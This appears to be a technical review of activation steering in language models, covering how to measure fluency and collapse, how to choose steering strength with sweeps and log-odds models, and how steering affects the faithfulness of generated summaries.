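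These measures are applied to one output at a time, so they cannot detect a model that gives nearly the same fluent answer to every prompt. Macocco and colleagues therefore measured how similar the outputs were to one another. The more successfully a method introduced the concept, the more alike its outputs became. Some of this similarity is inevitable because every text has to be about the same concept, such as carrots.

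### How far LLM judges agree with people

Unlike perplexity, an LLM judge can in principle distinguish an ornate sentence from a broken one. Its scores depend partly on its instructions. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), for example, instructs its judge not to penalise a text for stopping at the token limit. Without that instruction, the judge could count a sentence cut off in the middle as damage from steering. Macocco and colleagues found that their judge agreed better with people when it gave its score before its explanation.

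To check the judge, they rated 1,200 outputs themselves without knowing which model or method had produced each one. For fluency, their scores matched the judge's in about 85% of cases and differed by the full two points in only 15. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.62 for fluency and 0.78 for presence of the concept. On a small shared set, the human raters' average kappa with one another was 0.82 across all measures.

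*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found a similar gap between fluency and other properties in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the judge's ratings and agreed with 73% of those for fluency, compared with 97% for topic and 99% for sentiment. The fluency scale had five points and the sample included many poor texts, which makes exact agreement harder. But the reviewers saw the judge's scores before deciding whether to accept them, which may have made them more lenient.

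Language model judges can give the same text different fluency scores when they rate it more than once. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), GPT-4o mini scored the fluency of the same 250 texts three times, and its scores matched 87.6% of the time.

The largest human study among these sources is by Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions, then had 190 people and the same model, used as a judge, rate how comprehensible the texts were. Both sets of ratings began to fall at about the same steering strength, roughly 0.15 on the study's scale. Word variety also began to decline near that strength for most of the emotions.

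The abstract reports an average correlation of 0.776 between human and model ratings of quality, but the calculation in the paper uses ratings of emotional intensity. The similar decline in comprehensibility is therefore better evidence about fluency.

Taken together, these checks support using a judge to find the strength at which fluency starts to drop, but not to settle small differences between methods. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) provides an example of such a difference. It compares ordinary steering with a version that corrects for overlap between the steering directions:

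| | Mean perplexity | Judged fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.27 | 4.16 |
| Ordinary steering | 2.48 | 3.98 |
| Corrected steering | 2.60 | 4.00 |

Steering appears to reduce fluency slightly on both measures. The version with the larger reduction differs between them, but a difference of 0.02 in judged fluency is too small to matter.

### When fluent output means that steering failed

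In Macocco and colleagues' study, steering barely introduced the target concepts into the outputs of instruction-tuned models, and most of the outputs were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Asked to "Imagine a world", for example, a steered model would describe a world without bringing in the concept. Fluency scores stayed close to the maximum of 2 largely because steering had so little effect, though it did reduce toxic language to some extent.

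Macocco and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are much harder to steer than base models. Other studies have had more success. Xenos and colleagues steered one of the same models, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B, and tested two of the same methods. Its score for expressing an emotion rose from 19.7 out of 100 without steering to 61.9 with contrastive activation addition and 50.9 with Linear AcT. These scores count only settings at which fluency and relevance both stayed above 85%.

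Yang and colleagues also steered an instruction-tuned model, Gemma 2 2B, and found that the loss of fluency depended on the method. On scales from 0 to 2, a difference of means raised concept expression by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. A trained method called A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 and lowered fluency by only 0.07.

Instruction tuning may make some kinds of steering easier. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were choosing which software tool to use, replacing activations changed the output scores of instruction-tuned models more than those of base models. Choosing a tool is a much narrower task than writing a story, so this is only indirect evidence.

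Several differences in set-up could explain why Macocco and colleagues had so little success:

- **Strength.** Xenos and colleagues searched for the best strength for each concept. Macocco and colleagues describe no such search, although they recommend one for future work. A strength that is too low would produce exactly what they saw, with fluent text and almost no sign of the concept.
- **Location.** Xenos and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition to the residual stream at one layer. Macocco and colleagues applied it to the attention output at every layer.
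- **Examples.** To build vectors for the instruction-tuned models, Macocco and colleagues presented each sentence about a concept as the answer to "Tell me something." Two of their methods then used the activation at the last token, when the answer was already complete and the model no longer had to prepare to write about the concept. This may have weakened their vectors, but it cannot explain the failure of Linear AcT, which averages over tokens.

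The two studies also used different concepts and prompts, and neither isolates the effect of these choices. The low strength seems the most likely cause, because it could affect all three methods. A direct test would be to repeat the experiment at increasing strengths until the concept appears, then check how fluent the text still is.

### A minimal set of measures

Four measures cover the main failures. Each needs to be computed at every strength, including zero, with the same prompts and length limit:

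1. **Steering accuracy.** Without this, high fluency may only mean that steering had no effect.
2. **The share of collapsed outputs.** Pletenev's rule is a reasonable starting point: count an output as collapsed if it is empty or if fewer than half of its four-word sequences are distinct. A share is more informative than an average, which can hide one loop in ten outputs.
3. **Perplexity from a separate, named model.** Dividing it by the perplexity of the unsteered outputs makes changes easy to see. A large change in either direction is a reason to read the texts.
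4. **Fluency scores from an LLM judge.** People should check a sample of around 100 texts that includes bad ones, because a judge that gives almost everything the top score will agree with people on an easy sample.

The steered model's perplexity on fixed human text is a useful additional measure when the model must also do other tasks while steered. Summaries, rewrites and translations need a separate test of faithfulness to the source text.

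## Choosing the steering strength

A good steering strength gives the highest steering accuracy while keeping damage within limits the user set beforehand. No formula predicts this strength, so people find it with a sweep, in which they generate text at a series of strengths and measure the accuracy and damage at each one.

### Running a sweep

Only the strength should change during a sweep, while the vector, layer, prompts and length limit stay the same. The procedure is:

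1. Generate text without steering, then at a small strength, and keep doubling the strength until the text clearly breaks down.
2. Divide the range below that point into about eight even steps and generate around 100 outputs at each.
3. Record steering accuracy, judged fluency, perplexity and the share of collapsed outputs at every step, including zero.
4. Rule out every strength that exceeds a limit, and take the one with the highest steering accuracy from the rest.
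5. Repeat with finer steps around that strength.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) also recommends first finding the largest strength at which the model does not clearly degenerate, then searching below it for the strength that makes the concept most present while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. The paper gives two signs of degeneration, which are that a few tokens take most of the probability or that the output stops depending on the prompt.

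Each new model or vector needs its own range of strengths. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement, tried strengths up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activation vectors have smaller norms. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) searched for the best strength for several methods. It chose 1 for the difference of means and, for three other methods, 20 on most models but 2 on Gemma 7B.

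Test outputs should be as long as the ones the user needs, because a model may write well for a few sentences before it starts repeating itself. Some studies use completions of only 33 tokens, while *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* allows up to 1,024 when choosing a strength.

It also helps to repeat part of the sweep with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector does as much damage as the steering vector, the damage probably comes from how far the activations move rather than from the direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* compares each steering vector with ten random ones at the same strength.

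### A worked sweep

Suppose a company steers a model towards formality in its replies to customers. It decides that no more than 2% of outputs may collapse, and that fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2, may fall by no more than 0.2. The figures in this table are invented:

| Strength | Steering accuracy | Collapsed outputs | Perplexity relative to no steering | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.9 |
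| 1 | 24% | 0% | 1.01 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 51% | 0% | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 76% | 1% | 1.12 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 88% | 3% | 1.31 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 93% | 14% | 1.18 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 71% | 48% | 0.74 | 0.5 |

Steering accuracy is highest at strength 5, at 93%, but 14% of the outputs have collapsed. These figures add up to 107%, so at least 7% of the outputs count as both formal and collapsed. A judge that checks only for formality may well accept repetitive text such as "Yours faithfully, yours faithfully, yours faithfully". Strength 4 also breaks both limits, so the company should choose 3 and then try a few values between 3 and 4.

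Perplexity alone would have misled the company, because the loops at strengths 5 and 6 bring it down.

Published limits on steering strength vary. Xenos and colleagues only consider strengths at which fluency and adherence to the prompt both exceed 85 out of 100. *LocUS* (2026) allows the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text to double, but requires the model to keep at least 99% of its unsteered score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in 57 subjects. The *LocUS* limits protect knowledge well, but neither is measured on text the steered model has generated, so a model that gets stuck repeating itself could still pass.

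Another approach is to combine the measures into one score and choose the strength that maximises it. Yang and colleagues use the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency, each scored from 0 to 2:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any of the three measures is zero, but high scores on the others can offset a smaller loss. A fluent, relevant text that only partly expresses the concept scores 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5, as does a relevant text that fully expresses the concept but contains noticeable errors. A company writing to its customers would not consider these texts equally good, so it is safer to set a separate limit for each measure.

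For a summary or translation, the steering strength also needs a limit based on faithfulness to the source. Braun and colleagues found that steered models invent facts at strengths where the text still reads well.

### Why a small increase can have a large effect

In the invented sweep, raising the strength from 1 to 2 increases steering accuracy by 27 percentage points, more than twice the gain from 0 to 1. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this pattern in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat steering as a change in how strongly the model favours a concept before it takes the evidence in the prompt into account.

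Suppose the model detects a concept as a linear classifier would, by taking the dot product of the activation h with some weights w. Steering changes this to:

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

Each unit of strength therefore adds the same amount, w · v, whatever the input. In this account, the sum determines the log odds of the behaviour. If p is the probability of the behaviour, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The full formula, with some symbols changed to fit the notation used here, is:

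log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γNᵏ

- b is the log odds without steering or examples in the prompt.
- a is the amount that one unit of steering strength adds.
- N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt.
- γ and k set how much the examples add. Since k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

Suppose b = −4 and a = 2, and the prompt contains no examples:

| Strength | Log odds | Probability of the behaviour |
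|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% |

The log odds rise in a straight line, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve. The first step adds 10 percentage points, the next two add 38 each, and the last adds 10. A sweep of only strengths 0, 1 and 4 would miss the transition, and a user who saw little change at strength 1 might wrongly conclude that the vector was weak.

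Examples in the prompt shift the curve toward lower strengths. If γ = 1, k = 0.5 and N = 4, they add 2 to the log odds, so the behaviour reaches 50% at strength 1 instead of 2. A strength chosen with one prompt can be too high for another that already encourages the behaviour, so the user should repeat the sweep after changing the prompt.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a narcissist. They varied the steering strength and placed up to 128 examples in the prompt. They fitted the formula to the results at some strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The correlation was just as high for Llama 3.1 70B. It fell to 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

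This is strong evidence for the S-shaped curve, but only in a simple setting where the model chose between "Yes" and "No", so the experiment did not measure fluency. The formula also describes averages over many prompts. Individual prompts can respond differently, which is one reason some methods search for a separate strength for each input.

### What happens at higher strengths

The relationship is linear only over a limited range. It was linear for strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Beyond a point that varied by persona, the probability of the matching answer moved back towards 50%, or chance level.

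In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to cover this breakdown. They gave models pairs of answers to the same question, one with the target property and one with its opposite, and calculated preference and utility. Preference is how much more probable the first answer is than the second. Utility is based on the combined probability of both answers, which falls when the model shifts probability to text that does not answer the question. As the steering strength rose, preference increased linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and declined on either side.

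Their formula for preference multiplies the part that contains the steering strength by a factor D:

log odds of preference = (aα + β) × D(α) + b

β and b are constants. D is close to 1 at low strengths and shrinks as the activations move away from those the model normally produces. When D shrinks faster than aα grows, more steering makes the target property less likely. The formula fitted the measured curves for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B closely, with R² (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.95 in most cases. However, D has several adjustable parameters of its own, so it could fit many smooth curves. The close fit supports the shape of the curve more than the proposed cause.

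Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed how steering strength affects cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. They proved that in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, cross-entropy rises in proportion to the square of the strength when the strength is near zero. For example, if a strength of 1 adds 0.02, a strength of 2 adds about 0.08 and a strength of 3 about 0.18, which raises perplexity by about 2%, 8% and 20%. Cross-entropy followed the predicted U shape around zero in all eleven real language models they tested.

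Together, these results explain why intermediate steering strengths are often useful. As strength increases, damage to the text grows slowly at first, so steering accuracy can rise steeply before the text gets much worse.

At very high strengths, the damage stops growing because the steering vector already determines almost all of the output. Before a transformer converts the final activation into token scores, it rescales the activation to a standard size. If αv is far larger than everything else in the activation, the rescaled activation points almost exactly in the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, when the vector is added at every position, the token scores no longer depend on the prompt. A model steered this hard would write the same summary for any document. For a mathematics vector at a strength of 200, the most probable next words included "algebra", "geometric"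 and "Pythagorean", whatever the prompt.

### When knowledge starts to suffer

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (Soo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the damage over a wide range of strengths. Its method finds the sparse autoencoder features that differ most between two sets of examples, then computes a vector to activate those features. The paper compares this method with three other methods, including the difference of means, on Gemma 2 2B, using vectors of length one.

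The researchers first measured the steered model's perplexity on 100 web documents at strengths from 0 to 300 and compared it with the unsteered model's. Below a strength of about 40, perplexity stayed fairly close to normal for three of the four methods, but steering with a single autoencoder feature raised it more. Around 40, perplexity began to climb more steeply for all four. Above 150, every method produced incoherent text, so differences between them at those strengths mean little.

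They then tested knowledge and reasoning with a few questions per subject from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of it. Scores stayed near normal up to a strength of about 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero. Random guessing on MMLU would score 25%, so by then the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers.

Scores on MMLU-Pro rose slightly at low steering strengths for three of the methods. Soo and colleagues suggest that mild steering may act as helpful noise. Yang and colleagues also saw some scores improve under weak steering, but steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gains. This suggests that the gains depended on the particular direction, since noise should help equally either way.

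The thresholds of 40 and 50 apply to one small model steered at one layer. More generally, a strength that looks ideal for short, open-ended text may be too high for a task that depends on facts. Soo and colleagues selected optimal strengths by multiplying a score for the target behaviour by one for coherence, using 33-token continuations of "I think". For love, this gave a strength of 80, at which the model wrote fluent sentences such as "I love my parents, and there is no one more special to me." But with other vectors of the same length, knowledge scores were already falling at 80.

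### Which behaviours can be steered

The width of the useful range also depends on the behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20 in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also listed as *What Can We Actually Steer?*). They used GPT-4.1 to judge how well each answer showed the behaviour, as well as its coherence and relevance to the question.

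As the steering strength increased, expression of the behaviour typically rose to a peak at a low to moderate strength, then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Relevance averaged 44.0 out of 100 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were prompted to show the behaviour. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

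These averages understate how well steering can work, because they cover all trials, apparently including many at strengths that no careful user would choose. They are a better guide to steering without a sweep over strengths than to what it can achieve after one.

Average scores for the behaviour itself varied widely between categories:

| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
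| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

A fifth category, style and format, gave mixed results. Steering could produce double spacing, but it often did worse than prompting at writing in capital letters.

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply knowledge. A vector might make a model sound like a scientist without making it recall facts about Marie Curie's life. The results for public figures fit this explanation well, but the rest of the ranking is less certain. In the paper's sweep, character types and style reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of the order in the table. The averages may therefore partly reflect which behaviours can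 be steered across a wide range of strengths.

The best strength also depends on how many examples were used to build the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving at higher strengths. It is therefore worth repeating the strength sweep after rebuilding a vector with more data.

### Comparing methods at equal steering accuracy

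Suppose method A reaches a steering accuracy of 90% with a fluency of 1.5, and method B reaches 60% with a fluency of 1.8. Method B may preserve fluency better at the same accuracy, or it may just be steering less. To find out, the user can lower the strength of method A until its accuracy is also 60%, then compare fluency.

The sweep gives a rough estimate of the strength needed for a given accuracy. In the invented example, interpolating between strengths 2 and 3 puts 70% accuracy at about 2 + (70 − 51) / (76 − 51) = 2.76. Because accuracy can change abruptly, it is better to generate new text at 2.76 and measure its accuracy than to rely on the estimate. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) similarly adjusts its fixed-strength methods to the same average concept score before comparing their perplexity.

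One can also compare steering accuracy at a fixed level of text quality. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) did this for three undesirable traits, including sycophancy, in *Steer Like the LLM*. They searched for strengths that put coherence just above and just below a target level, then interpolated between them. The table compares two single-layer vectors on Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers trained the second vector to imitate how a prompt changes the activations.

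| Coherence | Trait score, difference of means | Trait score, trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| 80 out of 100 | 74.8 | 71.6 |
| The higher level reached by prompting | 34.8 | 48.8 |

The difference of means is slightly better for a user who can accept a coherence of 80, but clearly worse for one who needs more coherent text. A comparison at one coherence level can therefore be wrong at another. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting side effects against concept expression over each method's full range of strengths.

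### Choosing and testing on different data

The final result should be measured on different data from that used to choose the strength, because the highest score is partly due to chance. Suppose five strengths all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the user measures each on its own set of 50 prompts. Each measurement has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the highest of the five will be about 82% on average. On new prompts, the chosen strength will average 75%.

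The remedy is to use three separate sets of examples: one to build the vector, one to choose the strength and one to test it. *LocUS*, for instance, splits the 14,042 MMLU questions in half, choosing the strength on one half and reporting results on the other. Ye and colleagues repeat the choosing and testing over five random splits.

Closely related examples belong in the same set. For summaries, this means all prompts about one article should go together. *Playing Devil's Advocate* presents each question with its answers in two different orders and keeps both versions together when dividing the data. However, because it uses several random splits, 12 to 15% of the test questions were also used to choose the strength.

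Yang and colleagues chose strengths on the same data they used for evaluation, and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because they chose a single strength for each method across all its concepts, up to 500 of them. Choosing a separate strength for each concept from a handful of prompts would be much more likely to inflate the results by chance.

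## Steered summaries: control against faithfulness

A steered summary should have the intended property and still contain only what the source text supports. Researchers usually check a summary's content by measuring its word overlap with a reference summary, by comparing embeddings, or by testing whether the source supports each claim. Only the last method uses the source text.

### Comparing a summary with a reference

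A reference summary is an existing summary of the same document, usually written by a person. ROUGE measures how much wording a new summary shares with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Each score can be a precision (the share of the summary found in the reference), a recall (the share of the reference found in the summary) or an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

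Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the bridge plan on Tuesday". All three sentences have eight words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal:

| Summary | Faithful | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council approved the bridge plan on Tuesday" | No | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| "Councillors voted down the proposed bridge on Tuesday" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The false summary scores much higher because it differs from the reference by only one word.

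BERTScore is more tolerant of paraphrase. A language model converts every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. The score matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities, so "voted down" can get credit for resembling "rejected". However, "approved" and "rejected" appear in similar contexts, so they may also have similar embeddings, and one wrong word has little effect on an average over a whole summary.

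Both scores also depend on which facts the reference includes. NEWTS, a collection of news articles, has two references on different topics for each article. For an article about the US debt limit, one reference focuses on Congress and the other on the world economy. A summary that closely matches one could score badly against the other.

The scores fell slightly when Braun and colleagues used a prompt to ask for positive or negative summaries, probably because the references were neutral. A lower ROUGE or BERTScore can therefore mean that a summary contains invented facts, covers different facts or has a different tone.

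### Checking each claim against the source

A source-support check splits the summary into short claims and compares each one with the source. People can do this, but researchers often use an LLM judge. In *MaxIM* (2026), the judge labels each claim as entailed (the source fully supports it), contradicted or neutral (the source does not support it).

Take the source sentence "The council rejected the bridge plan on Tuesday by seven votes to four" and the summary "On Tuesday the council unanimously rejected the bridge plan, to the relief of residents":

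| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The council rejected the bridge plan | Entailed |
| It did so on Tuesday | Entailed |
| The vote was unanimous | Contradicted |
| Residents were relieved | Neutral |

The source supports two of the four claims, so claim precision is 0.5. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) also measures claim recall, the share of the source's claims that appear in the summary. Here the source makes three claims: the rejection, the day and the vote count. The summary gets the first two right, so its recall is 0.67.

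Scoring whole sentences is stricter. The judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) accepts a sentence only if the source supports every factual claim in it, so this summary would score zero.

A claim check can miss several kinds of distortion:

- **Omission.** A summary can leave out the most important fact without saying anything false. Claim recall catches this but treats trivial and important facts alike. *OmitEHR* (2026), which deals with hospital records, first identifies the important information in the record and then tests whether the summary covers it.
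- **Changed certainty.** If a document says that a study "proved" something, a summary that says the study "suggested" it has weakened the claim. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives this error its own label. Its judge also expects a summary to reproduce a document's false claims, because the test is whether the summary represents the document.
- **Slant.** Every claim can have support while the selection of claims makes the news sound better or worse than it does in the source.

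In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) use two popular tools, FActScore and VeriScore, to compare claims with outside knowledge. A true statement that isn't in the source would pass this check, although it is unfaithful by the definition used here. The choice of evidence can change a result. For science news, Liu and colleagues found that human-written references scored below the average of five language models when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when outside knowledge counted too. The writers had added explanations of technical terms, which the dataset's instructions invited.

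LLM judges can also favour their own writing, so Liu and colleagues excluded each model's scores for its own summaries. The judge in a steering test should likewise be a different model from the one being steered.

### How Braun and colleagues tested steering

Braun and colleagues steered summaries towards or away from four properties: a topic, positive sentiment, toxicity and readability. Their thirteen models were four from the Llama 3 family, five from Qwen3 and four from Gemma 3, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. They used three sets of source texts:

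| Source texts | Typical length | Summary requested | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, messenger-style conversations | 3 to 30 messages | One sentence | 50 |
| NEWTS, news articles | 250 to 1,000 tokens | Three sentences | 150 |
| Scientific papers | About 6,000 tokens | Ten sentences | 300 |

The researchers computed each steering vector as a difference between mean activations at the last token of each example, and added it at middle to late layers. For sentiment, toxicity and readability, they used 100 contrasting pairs each, generated with Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each of 50 topics, they contrasted its description with those of the other 49. They tried eleven steering strengths from −5 to 5, usually with summaries of 250 documents at each setting.

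The table gives results for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters on news articles. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and toxicity runs from 0 to 1. Readability is a US school grade, so lower numbers mean simpler text. The last two columns show the effect of adding an instruction to the prompt instead of steering.

| Property | Strength −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Prompt against | Prompt for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
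| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| School grade (steered towards simplicity) | 14.3 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

At a strength of 2, steering makes the summaries far more positive than prompting does. At a strength of 1, it is slightly weaker than prompting, with a sentiment score of 0.20 against 0.27, although the paper describes steering at this strength as matching or exceeding prompting. When steering for readability, raising the strength from 1 to 2 makes the text harder to read again and the scores about twice as variable between summaries, probably because the stronger steering damages the text.

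A summary can score high on the target property and still be unusable. For example, one of the two sentiment measures uses a list of words rated as positive or negative, so a mere string of positive words can score high.

The models were hard to steer toward toxicity, probably because of their safety training. Llama 8B wrote toxic summaries only at steering strengths of about 2 and above, where the text was already badly damaged. Steering away from toxicity had no measurable benefit because the unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity.

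Steering one property rarely changed the others until text quality collapsed. The exception was steering for toxicity, which also made summaries more negative, though steering for sentiment did not make them more toxic.

### Invented facts, then repetition

The paper's appendices contain examples of both stages of failure that Braun and colleagues describe. Invented facts appear first, followed by repetition of words associated with the steering direction.

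Llama 1B invented facts in its summaries of the Finnair article when steered in either direction. At a strength of 1.5, it turned criticism of the airline into praise, and at −1.5, it wrote that Finnair had suggested a lack of air travel in the region might have caused the loss of Flight MH17.

Some errors do not fit the steering direction. The positive summary also calls Singapore Airlines a partner of Finnair in the oneworld alliance, though that airline is not a member. Even the unsteered summary contradicts itself, stating that Finnair admitted flying over Ukraine and then that people criticised its decision not to fly there. An evaluation therefore needs to compare errors in a steered summary with those the model makes without steering.

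A single summary can misrepresent its source and then break down into repetition. One news article reported that UK energy bills had risen by 55% in a decade although households were using less energy. When the researchers steered Llama 1B away from toxicity at a strength of −1.5, its summary began with "positive trends in the energy and spending aspects" of family life, moved on to "the warmth and the satisfaction of the natural" and ended by repeating "the positive and the". At −5, the model wrote little except "and".

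At a steering strength of 1.5 towards toxicity, the same model wrote that the national statistics office was exaggerating and included the sentence "The article is a joke" twice. At a strength of 5, it repeated one swear word.

### How much faithfulness the summaries lost

The study checks faithfulness automatically with ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare summaries with references. For sentiment steering on Llama 8B, both scores stayed stable at steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell beyond that range. Someone relying on these scores could conclude that a strength of 1.5 was safe.

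The appendices contain two direct measures of faithfulness, and one of them contradicts that conclusion. In a human evaluation of news summaries, Braun and colleagues counted contradictions of the source in 25 summaries at each setting:

| Model | Steered property | Strength −1.5 | No steering | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B | Readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
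| Llama 8B | Sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B | Readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On Llama 8B, contradictions rose from 1 to 3 or 4 within the range where ROUGE and BERTScore barely changed.

These counts are small, and a difference of three in 25 summaries could easily be due to chance. Pooling the models and directions gives somewhat stronger evidence, with 26 contradictions in 100 summaries steered for sentiment, 15 in 100 steered for readability, and 5 in 50 unsteered summaries. Chance alone is fairly unlikely to explain the difference between sentiment steering and no steering. The difference between sentiment and readability steering is less certain.

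The count may also miss many invented details, because it covers contradictions of the source. For example, a summary could claim that passengers felt "great relief" without contradicting an article that never mentions their feelings. The paper does not report how many people did the counting or whether they knew which summaries were steered.

For the other direct measure, GPT-5 mini rated summaries from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source and for fluency. Braun and colleagues compared its ratings with BERTScore and with the share of word pairs that are distinct:

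| Strength | Faithfulness | BERTScore | Fluency | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
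| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Faithfulness changes little between steering strengths of −1 and 1, then falls quickly outside that range. Average BERTScore and the average faithfulness rating have a correlation of 0.99 across the eleven strengths, mostly because of the collapsed text at −5 and 5. Between 0 and 1, BERTScore falls by 0.06 while faithfulness falls by only 0.01. The researchers conclude that their automatic scores are good substitutes for a judge. The comparison shows that BERTScore is useful for finding the strength at which summaries collapse, but it does not test whether BERTScore can identify an individual summary with an invented fact.

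The paper does not name the model or the steered property behind this table. The property was almost certainly readability, because the judge's rating for simplicity rises from 0.17 at a strength of −1 to 0.80 without steering and 0.92 at 1. The table may therefore underestimate the loss of faithfulness from sentiment steering. The paper also does not make clear whether the judge rated 250 summaries at each strength or 250 in total (about 23 per strength).

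These ratings do not follow the two-stage pattern. At a strength of 1.5, fluency fell by 0.29 and faithfulness by only 0.09, so a user would notice the bad writing first. The claim that invention comes before repetition is based mainly on individual examples, and may apply more to sentiment than to readability. The average could also hide serious errors, because a fall of 0.09 could mean that every summary became slightly less accurate or that one in ten became almost entirely false.

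### Why sentiment led to more invention

A cheerful summary of bad news has to change what the text says or leave some of it out. Braun and colleagues argue that this conflict between the steering direction and the source leads the model to invent details. A simpler summary can usually keep the same facts in shorter words and sentences.

The training examples may have added to the difference. For readability, Claude wrote a simple and a sophisticated summary of the same short article, so both described the same events. For sentiment, it wrote a positive and a negative sentence on the same topic, but the two did not have to report the same facts. A pair like "The new clinic cut waiting times" and "The new clinic lost patients' records" differs in what happened as well as in tone. The resulting vector could push the model towards reporting good events rather than towards describing the source's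 events favourably. Building the vector from pairs that report the same event in two tones would test this explanation.

The comparison between the two properties is also not quite fair, because the researchers multiplied both vectors by 1.5 without first giving them the same length. If the sentiment vector was longer, it moved the activations further, which could explain some of the additional errors.

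Readability steering can still change the meaning. The article about the debt limit reported a warning that the United States was days away from causing a global economic disaster unless politicians acted. When steering and the prompt both favoured complex language, Llama 3B wrote that the country "is precipitating a global economic calamity", which turns a conditional warning into a claim that the disaster is already under way. When both favoured simple language, the summary kept the condition.

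Milder sentiment steering can add interpretation without obviously reversing a fact. Qwen 32B summarised a conversation in which a student, John, asks his teacher about homework and complains about work. All three versions mention exercises 2 and 3 on page 15:

| Strength | John's state of mind in the summary |
|---|---|
| −1 | "feeling isolated and resentful", with a "sense of helplessness" |
| 0 | He "vents about his toxic work environment" |
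| 1 | "engaged and open to solutions" |

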